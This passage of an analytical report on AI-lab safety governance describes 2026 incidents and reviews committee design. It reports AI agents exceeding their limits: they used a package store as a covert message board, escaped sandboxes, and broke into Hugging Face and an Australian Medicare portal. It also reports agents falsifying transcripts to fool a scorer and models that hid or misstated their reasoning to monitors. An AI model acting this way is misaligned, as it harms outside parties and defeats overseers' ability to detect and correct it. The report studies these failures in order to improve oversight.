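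OpenAI thought Van Rootselaar's conduct was bad enough to ban her, but closing her account removed its best way of seeing what she might do next. It also told nobody who could find out more. The police can compare a tip with information that an AI company does not have, such as records of earlier visits to a home. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the shooting, though British Columbia claims that a warning could have.

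OpenAI also has options short of calling the police. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes a change from July 2026, under which OpenAI notifies parents with linked accounts if it bans their child for violating its rules on violence. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could end a chat if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might pause the accounts of users who repeatedly did this. These measures intrude less than a police referral, but ending a chat does not warn anyone else.

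OpenAI also disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the new rule is too loose or still too strict. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The report would be much more useful if it also included the number of cases that staff debated but did not refer, and how many of those users went on to hurt someone. The public knows about the June 2025 debate only because a shooting followed, and there may have been many similar debates about people who never harmed anyone.

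A fuller public account of the Tumbler Ridge decision may take some time. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce information about its policies and Van Rootselaar's interactions with its applications. The Canadian Press reported on 30 October that the company was challenging the order in court.

### What a written threshold and a named decider could settle

OpenAI already had a threshold in June 2025, so the lack of one cannot explain the decision. With a written threshold, reviewers treat similar users alike, a nervous employee cannot report someone on a hunch, and staff who object to a decision can argue that it breaks the rule. But a threshold also gives a company a defensible reason to stop considering any case that falls short of it. The employees who wanted to call the police had to show that the chats revealed imminent planning, and a person who is planning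 an attack may never mention in a chat when it will happen.

Something similar happened with GPT-4o, although in that case OpenAI had no measure of the fault the testers had sensed, whereas here it had a standard that was a poor fit for the danger. In both cases, the people who were worried had to argue against a formal result that seemed to favour the other side. A threshold works better if reviewers can also escalate a case that falls below it, provided they explain why in writing.

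When OpenAI changed its criteria may also matter. O'Leary gave no exact date but wrote that the company had been changing its referral process over the previous several months, so some of the changes probably came before the shooting. If the more flexible criteria were already in force, a second look at accounts banned under the old ones might have brought Van Rootselaar's to police attention in time. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March 2026 Solomon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. That was a sensible request. A review group that concludes its threshold was too high should reopen the recent cases that fell just below it.

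If OpenAI had named one person to make the decision, there would be no dispute about whether the leadership or the staff made it, and that person would have had to record the reasons. Employees who disagreed would also have known whom to persuade. In a discussion among a dozen people, each can reasonably assume that somebody else will take the matter further.

However, a named person applying the same threshold to the same chats might well have reached the same decision. Someone who expects to be blamed personally for the next shooting also has a strong incentive to refer every doubtful case, and the users who lose their privacy as a result are unlikely to find out who was responsible. Asking an outside expert for a second opinion whenever the reviewers disagree would reduce the risk of both missed threats and unnecessary referrals, though it would be slow if the danger were imminent.

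Neither device settles how much privacy people should give up for a small chance of preventing a killing. OpenAI decided that alone in June 2025. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged Canadian ministers to bring chatbots under the law, which would give elected politicians more say in such decisions.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

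The sources told her that the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models internal. Several employees felt executives were out of touch with the danger, and some feared they would put profits before safety.

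These reported concerns come from unnamed people and are much harder to assess than the two decisions from 2025. "Many employees" could mean a majority or a small minority. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a journalist, and some of the sources worked outside the two companies. But a source had already described serious concern among researchers in August, in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Part of the worry also matches OpenAI's own disclosures, including that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning.

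An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that a model can be dangerous even if only the company uses it, and that Anthropic was prepared to delay or withhold models at a cost to itself. The spokesperson said, as an example, that Anthropic had delayed a recent model's training to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that no executive had answered the specific charge of putting profits first, although Anthropic's remark about cost comes close to doing so.

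Anthropic makes a good point about internal use. Unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a company that cancels a release but lets its own staff and agents use the model removes only some of the danger. Any review group that considers these warnings would therefore have to examine internal use as well as release.

It is unclear how many of the employees had objected in writing to someone with the authority to act. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the article by calling for the public to hear from the employees directly. Whether they would agree may depend on how well the law protects them. It would also help to know which models and test results they had in mind. An executive can easily dismiss a general fear that models are becoming too dangerous, but would find it harder to dismiss a colleague who is willing to explain to the board how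 a named model failed a test.

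## How findings travelled in the 2026 agent incidents

A warning can also fail because it never reaches anyone with the authority to act. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Some OpenAI staff had noticed agents misbehaving in a related way about six weeks earlier, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not learn in time how serious the misbehaviour was.

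Two reports of 26 August contain most of the public evidence. OpenAI described its investigation in a technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published, is by two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so the only public account of how OpenAI's staff handled the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI.

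### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI trained and tested the agents in sandboxes. Many had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. The agents discovered that they could leave each other messages there, and later that they could use flaws in the store to get online.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Many agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

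| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. |
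| 4–7 July | The agents' activity made Artifactory crash. Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it, rebuilt it and resumed testing. |
| 8 July | Agents got back online and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. |
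| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to agents inside its own network, and staff began stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. It was already briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee. |
| 28 July | OpenAI announced that the committee and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would review the incident after the investigation. |
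| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report. |

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attack was flagged by the company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort real threats from routine noise. The agents had spread through several of the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

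OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck. The alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own network. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI, the company might have learned of its involvement only from Hugging Face, which had found the address of an OpenAI server among its evidence.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took full control of a machine and created an administrator account.

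OpenAI informed its directors quickly. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on its new controls. SAG's role is less clear. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that its investigation and remedies had gone through its usual safety governance and then describes SAG and the committee. It gives no dates or conclusions for either body's review. SAG's members are company leaders and may have heard about the attack informally much sooner. It is not known whether anyone used the group's fast track for urgent risks.

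### Three warnings before the attack

The team that saw the message board in late May had the best chance to prevent the July attack. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what it did next. The team may have kept the observation to itself or told someone who did not pass it on. Agents were already having some effect outside the company on 26 May, when they used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

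Training continued in the meantime, which made the delay more harmful. OpenAI later examined a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had become more common as the run went on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that models were sometimes rewarded after using methods OpenAI had not intended. If someone had escalated the observation in May, OpenAI could have corrected the training before the behaviour became established.

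The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June had a reasonable excuse, because ExploitGym is a hacking test and signs of hacking can look like the test working properly. But each agent was supposed to attack only the software it had been given, and the responders had worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. At least two groups of employees therefore knew about the message board by the end of June. When Artifactory crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know the message board existed.

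The staff who dealt with the crash competently fixed a software flaw. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, on 6 July, told its maker about the vulnerability. But they did not find out why the agents had broken in or what they had been telling each other, and the rebuild incidentally wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

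Part of the difficulty was that the problem belonged to two departments. A security engineer looks for the vulnerability and closes it, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what people intend, would be more likely to ask why hundreds of agents were looking for vulnerabilities. OpenAI now acknowledges that this kind of behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

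A review group could probably have helped most with the decision to resume testing. OpenAI could have required an alignment specialist and a member of SAG to read the file before anyone restarted a test in which agents had seized administrator control. This review would have delayed testing by perhaps a few days. It would have worked only if the file included the observations from May and June, so someone would also have had to search for earlier reports about the same agents.

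The people who maintained the test had a different clue. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An unsolved task may just be very hard, but 198 of them would have justified checking whether some were impossible.

In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary published the same day, says they "should have". The stronger wording seems right for 5 July, when staff had clear evidence that agents had taken over part of the company's infrastructure. It is a harsher judgement on the team in May, which may have seen only one agent using the board.

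### Why the monitors were not running

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs for its most advanced models and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

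The monitors would have found clear signs that something was wrong in the written reasoning of both the agents that attacked Hugging Face and those that refused. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and then took part anyway. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. A few refused and called the attack unethical.

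OpenAI had turned off some safeguards, as it normally does when measuring the most a model can do. But it could have left the monitors running, because a monitor that only watches does not change the model's score. This would have taken some extra computing power.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but perhaps too optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. They may do less well with kinds nobody has seen. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one decided that the test could continue.

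Monitors also depend on accurate records. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to run one command while appearing to run another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. All the cases it noticed were small-scale, but it may have missed others, since successful falsification is hard to see. The agents showed no sign of disguising their reasoning, so a monitor reading the chain of thought would probably have caught the falsification. Such a monitor might work less well on GPT-6 Astra, which is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

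### The August pauses and new safeguards

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then considered the remaining work case by case. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. Four days later, staff found and shut down another version from the same family.

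OpenAI announced broader changes on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, as OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra*. Many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity also remained paused under the stricter security rules. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first, which was sensible because stopping that research would have delayed the work needed to end the pause.

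OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or a test, and whenever Astra uses tools at all. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity for every token (a short piece of text) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

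OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something suspicious. The emergency rule then gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so agents would have about an hour before a pause, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers, which would be useful at night. An hour is still a long time, though, when hundreds of agents can work together.

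The new rule depends on OpenAI knowing how capable a model is. Pachocki said the monitors were missing because the company had underestimated a model, and the same mistake could leave a future model below the cut-off. Monitoring every model that uses tools would avoid this, but would cost more.

OpenAI is also introducing some safeguards earlier. It applies its alignment methods at more stages of training, including better ways to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. It requires stronger isolation for systems that run model-written code and has removed shared services that agents might exploit. These changes could have helped in May, when the agents were still in training and all of them had access to Artifactory.

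According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any part of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later, its summary of the incident described them as a response to both the attack and Astra's abilities. The two accounts do not quite contradict each other, because OpenAI would have needed most of what it announced on 18 August for Astra anyway.

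Better monitoring and isolation would not have helped the people who had already seen something in May and June. OpenAI addressed that problem in the technical report by promising a protocol for escalating misaligned behaviour. The protocol is supposed to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. OpenAI was still developing parts of it in late August. The protocol would be considerably better if it also required staff to report behaviour they could not explain, since nobody in May would have thought to list agents using a package store as a message board among the triggers.

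### The Australian Medicare portal

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its records for other misbehaviour by its agents. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, it discovered on 11 August that an agent had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The agent had been researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the restrictions.

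Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the agent read public and non-public files and wrote some files to an internal server. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government found evidence that it had seen patients' records. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, initially warned that the agent might have affected three other health or crime statistics websites. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, his deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent's visits to those sites appeared to have been normal.

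OpenAI told the government about the breach on 10 September by emailing an address that researchers use to report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, informed the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He was angry about the delay and that the news had come through a public mailbox.

TechRadar counts 84 days between the breach and the notice. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, and it then took another 30 to tell the government. It may have spent some of those 30 days working out what the agent had done. But Services Australia needed only a short warning to start its own investigation and preserve its records, and OpenAI could have sent the details later.

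OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, published preliminary findings the next day, and corrected and expanded them over the following five weeks. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal test solutions, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The early mistake did little harm because Hugging Face could already compare its evidence with OpenAI's. Early notice was less urgent for Hugging Face, which had already found and stopped the attack, than for Services Australia, which had noticed nothing and depended on OpenAI to tell it.

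People also disagreed about how serious the Medicare breach was. Marles called its impact "relatively minor". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, saw it as a significant escalation compared with other recent incidents (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Both views are defensible. The agent took little of value, but it got past a government's access controls to answer a question about health spending. A company that ranks incidents only by damage would put this one near the bottom. It should also consider how the agent behaved, because the next agent that gets past such controls may find something more valuable.

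The Australian side had problems too. Its systems had missed the intrusion, and Albanese promised that the investigation would examine why. The email then took five days to reach the Signals Directorate from Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported that emails and texts showed delays and worries in Canberra. OpenAI could have avoided at least some of the delay by phoning the directorate directly. A developer whose agents use the internet should compile a list of such contacts in advance.

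### Anthropic's breaches and the lengths of the delays

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. These were the first three of the four incidents Anthropic has now described. Axios notes that the disclosure followed OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records.

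How to judge Anthropic's response depends on when it found the breaches. If it started looking only after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, it had missed activity from April for at least 82 days but then told the public within nine days. If someone at Anthropic had known since May, the company had a serious problem with escalation. The available dates are consistent with either possibility.

The table gives the delays for all three cases and separates the earlier misbehaviour at OpenAI from the attack. The delay for the attack runs from the first intrusion into Hugging Face to the day OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

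| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to internal escalation | Discovery to notifying the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents using a message board | About 14 days (12 May to late May) | At least 35 days (the responsible leaders were still unaware on 5 July) | Not applicable (OpenAI's own systems) |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 days (11 to 20 July) | Board committee: at most 1 day; SAG: unknown | Same day (20 July) |
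| Medicare portal | 54 days (18 June to 11 August) | Unknown | 30 days (to 10 September) |
| Anthropic's test breaches | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A review group can do little about the first column of figures. It can recommend more monitoring, as SAG could have done for ExploitGym, but engineers have to build the monitors and someone has to be available to read the alerts. The group can't review a breach until a person or a program detects it. The delays of 54 days in the Medicare case and nine days in the Hugging Face case were mainly due to failures of detection.

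The 35-day delay at OpenAI was a failure of escalation, because employees had seen the behaviour but the people who needed to know had not heard about it. Most of the 30 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia were probably also a failure of escalation. A review group could shorten such delays by requiring staff to report any unauthorised access to an outside system to the group on the day they discover it, and by naming one person to contact the victim, whatever deadline the law sets.

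It could also ask for a weekly list of alerts that staff had investigated and dismissed. Most would be harmless, and senior people would find them dull to read. But in the first week of July the list would have included the 27 June decision, which mentioned a message board, while there was still time to ask what the agents were using the board for.

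## Committee size and membership: biosafety rules and group experiments

A weekly list of dismissed alerts is useful only if someone reading it knows enough to notice an unusual one. AI developers rarely disclose how many people would read such a list or who they would be, but US federal rules set the minimum size and make-up of similar committees in biology and medicine.

### Three committees with at least five members

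Institutional biosafety committees review laboratory work with engineered genetic material. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, sets their rules, which apply to institutions that receive its funding. NIH (2024) requires at least five members who together can assess the safety of the research and identify risks to public health or the environment. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the surrounding community. Some work requires particular specialists, such as a biological safety officer for laboratories at the two highest containment levels.

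Institutional review boards, which review research on people, also need at least five members under both the general federal rules and those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (Isidor, 2003, *IRB members should be knowledgeable, diverse*). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), at least one member must be mainly concerned with science and at least one with nonscientific matters. One must have no affiliation with the institution and no close relative who has one. The FDA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also forbid a board made up entirely of one profession.

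Dual-use research, such as an experiment showing how a virus might evade a vaccine, has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm. A 2024 federal policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order superseded its implementation, according to Harvard Medical School's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) formally replaced the 2024 policy on 20 July 2026.

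The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of several listed ways and could seriously harm society. Research that might do this needs two reviews. First, the institution's review entity assesses the risks and benefits together with the lead researcher. This entity must have at least five members with relevant expertise in the life sciences. A single independent federal body then makes a recommendation to the agency that would fund the work.

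The changeover is slow. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept projects it had already flagged on hold until the new guidance and the federal body were in place. The policy allowed 90 days for the federal body, 120 for guidance and 180 for the institutions' review entities, so the last deadline falls in January 2027. It is also unclear which institutions need a review entity, because one passage covers those that propose or support federally funded research with dangerous potential, and another covers all those that receive federal life sciences funding. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion.

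| Rule | Biosafety committee | Human-subjects board | Dual-use review entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expertise | Engineered genetic material and its risks, plus specialists for some work | At least one scientist and one non-scientist | At least five members able to review this kind of research |
| Outside members | At least 2 | At least 1 | Encouraged but not required |
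| Conflicts of interest | No reviewing a project the member works on or has a direct financial interest in | No reviewing a project in which the member has a conflicting interest | No conflicts with the research under review |

### What the requirements are for

A committee of five can include several kinds of expertise, and the rules on expertise can require more members. Virginia Tech (2019) lists seven roles on its biosafety committee, though some apply only to certain experiments. One person can fill more than one role. At UCLA, a member with expertise in several fields counts towards several of the quorum requirements.

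An AI developer could work out the size of its review group in the same way. A group that reviews biological, cybersecurity and misalignment risks probably needs an expert in each, someone who understands the safeguards, and someone who knows how people use the product. That makes five people, without any cover for absences.

The non-scientist member is there partly to ask questions that specialists have stopped asking, such as whether a patient would understand a consent form. Such a member might have asked whether GPT-4o's constant praise was good for people, even though no test measured this. A group consisting only of machine-learning researchers would break the FDA's rule against drawing all members from a single profession.

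Outside members represent people who could suffer from an accident, and their careers do not depend on the institution. They can only help if they attend, so William & Mary, a university in Virginia, requires at least one to be present before its biosafety committee can do business. But on a committee of five, the other members can easily outvote a single outsider. The dual-use policy encourages institutions to include local people but does not require it, perhaps because its reviewers handle more sensitive material.

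The people who know most about a project often have a stake in it, so the conflict rules let members with a conflict answer the committee's questions but not take part in the review. The FDA's rules, as reproduced in FindLaw's *IRB membership*, also let boards invite outside experts to help with complex issues without giving them a vote. In the invented case, the virologist who ran the test and the engineer who built the filter could therefore both explain the finding to the group without judging it.

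Financial interests are harder for an AI company to handle. A university biologist can usually review a colleague's experiment without making or losing money. Employees of an AI developer often own shares in it, and a delayed release could affect the value of those shares. A strict version of the biosafety rule on financial interests might disqualify almost everyone on the staff. A company could at least exclude people whose bonus or promotion depends on the release, and add outsiders who own no shares.

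Biosafety committees have more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Researchers need a committee's approval before they can start many kinds of experiment. An institution that takes NIH money cannot drop this requirement, whereas an AI company can usually rewrite its own rules.

The public can also find out more about biosafety committees. Institutions must release the minutes of committee meetings on request, and NIH publishes the names and roles of the people on its own committee. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy from August that would replace the current guidelines, would require institutions to post their membership lists, minutes and incident reports online. They could redact the minutes first, according to CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* (2026), a summary by a training provider. They would also have to notify NIH of the most serious incidents within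 24 hours and send a complete report within 30 days.

The NIH draft would let one or a few members approve some lower-risk work on the committee's behalf, which NIH (2026) does not currently permit. An AI review group reviewing dozens of small model updates may need something similar. However, someone has to decide which updates are low-risk, and the GPT-4o update would probably have counted as low-risk. Letting the reviewer refer a case to the full committee, as the draft does, would help.

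The dual-use policy also has an audit rule worth copying. Researchers must attest in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and the federal body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Most review groups see only what other people decide to send them. An AI company's group could reread a random sample of the tests that staff had cleared on their own to find out how often staff were wrong.

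### Whether these committees work

There is little evidence that these committees prevent harm. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 empirical studies of American human-subjects boards. Researchers had learned a good deal about how the boards worked and how much they varied, but the review concluded that more work was needed to establish how well they protected participants. Evidence is scarce partly because nobody can count the injuries that a board prevented, and because there is no obvious group of similar institutions without boards for comparison.

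There is much better evidence that the quality of review is uneven. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) records what happened when 43 sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs reviewed the same study. One exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. At most one of these decisions can have been right. All the boards worked under the same federal rules, so the rules alone did not produce consistent judgements.

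In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested whether boards would notice a plainly bad proposal. Its staff made up a medical device company and a gel for surgeons to put inside patients after operations. Two boards rejected the study over safety concerns. A third, a commercial board that charged for its reviews, approved it unanimously. Three boards are too few to show how common such failures are, but the third board's approval shows that a board can satisfy the rules on paper and still miss a serious danger.

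Institutional loyalty is a more general problem. The inspector general of the US health department warned in *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform* (1998) that clinical research brings institutions money and prestige, and that institutions expect their boards to support those interests while protecting patients. Boards typically had very few outsiders to counter this pressure. The boards also had too many studies to review in too little time, often without enough expertise.

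An AI developer's review group probably faces more of this pressure, because a single release can matter more to the company than a single study does to a university. No federal rule requires the group to have outside members, either. The committee rules therefore seem better as a minimum than as a model. A group could meet all of them and still be poor, but a group of three people from the same team would not meet them.

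### Facts that only one person knows

A committee of able and honest people can still fail to use what its members know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. They had designed candidate A to be the best, and 83 per cent of groups chose A when every member had read all the information.

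Other groups had the same information between them, but no member had all of it. Everyone read about A's faults, but the researchers divided A's good qualities among the four members, so each saw only a few. The members could have recognised A as the best candidate by sharing what they had read. About a quarter of them preferred A before the discussion, and only 18 per cent of the groups chose A after it, so discussion did not help.

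Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can find the right answer only by combining facts they hold separately. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. The hidden-profile groups mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than those only one member knew, a difference of about two standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Groups that brought up more of their unique facts made better decisions. Whether groups met face to face or by computer made no difference.

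People neglect what only they know for several reasons. More people can bring up a shared fact, and the others can confirm it, so it seems more reliable. Members also tend to mention facts that support the choice they already prefer, and in a hidden profile those facts favour the wrong candidate.

The warnings at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face have a similar structure. Different employees knew about the message board, the takeover of Artifactory and the unsolved test tasks. Each fact had a fairly innocent explanation, but together they were alarming. The experiments suggest that a meeting of these employees might not have been enough. They could have spent an hour discussing the Artifactory crash, if that was what most of them had heard about.

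A review group with members from different teams, such as a biologist, a security engineer and a lawyer, benefits from their knowledge only if each of them shares what the others don't know. They will tend to discuss the summary that everyone read before the meeting. If that summary leaves out the biologist's doubts about her own test, the group may never hear them.

Stasser, Taylor and Hanna (1989) found that groups mentioned 46 per cent of shared facts, which all members already had, and only 18 per cent of unshared ones. The gap was wider in groups of six than in groups of three. Giving the discussion more structure led people to mention more facts, but mostly shared ones, so a longer or more orderly discussion may not bring out what only some members know.

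A more promising approach is to tell the group each member's area of expertise. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) gave groups a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. Members mentioned more of their extra clues when the whole group knew which member was the expert on each suspect. The chair of a review group could do the same by telling the group each specialist's subject and asking each specialist, before general discussion, what they know that is not in the summary. Reviewers could also write down their verdicts and reasons before hearing anyone else's.

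The experiments are a limited guide to real committees. Most used people with no stake in the result, and the researchers arranged the shared facts to point to the wrong answer. In a real review, the evidence that everyone has read will often point to the right answer. But a company most needs a review group when that evidence is misleading.

### How much each extra reviewer adds

If each reviewer independently has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a serious flaw in a safety argument, each has a 0.7 chance of missing it. The chance that three reviewers all miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so at least one of them spots it about 66 per cent of the time. For *n* reviewers, the chance that at least one spots the flaw is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

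The gains from adding reviewers shrink quickly. Going from one reviewer to five adds 53 percentage points, and going from five to ten adds only 14. Each extra member also has less time for other work and is one more person who could leak the material.

Assuming that reviewers are independent also overstates how many flaws a group will catch. Reviewers who studied the same subject, read the same papers and work with the same tools tend to miss the same things. Suppose that nobody with the group's shared training would notice 40 per cent of serious flaws, and that each reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of spotting any other flaw. Each still catches 30 per cent of flaws overall (0.6 × 0.5), so a company that tested them one at a time could not distinguish them from independent reviewers with the same catch rate.

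| Reviewers | Chance of catching the flaw if independent | Chance with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

Because the reviewers share a blind spot, even a thousand of them could not catch more than 60 per cent of flaws. Adding one outsider with different training would help much more. If the outsider had a 30 per cent chance of spotting any flaw, including those in the blind spot, the five original reviewers and the outsider would together catch about 71 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for ten reviewers with the same training. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the biosafety and human-subjects rules require different kinds of members as well as a minimum number.

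Incentives can have a similar effect, because a reviewer may notice a flaw and keep quiet. A larger group would still help if reviewers made this choice independently, since somebody would probably speak up. But they often face the same pressure at the same time, such as a rival's launch or a stock market listing. Suppose this pressure keeps every reviewer from objecting before half of all releases. Even if the reviewers are otherwise independent, five would stop only 42 per cent of flaws and ten only 49 per cent.

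The calculation also assumes that the group acts if one reviewer finds the flaw. If a majority must see it, and five independent reviewers vote without persuading one another, they will catch it only 16 per cent of the time, less often than a single reviewer would. A reviewer who alone spots a flaw is in the same position as the student who alone has read something good about candidate A. The company could require an answer to any member's written objection before the group votes. This would produce more false alarms, which would take time to deal with.

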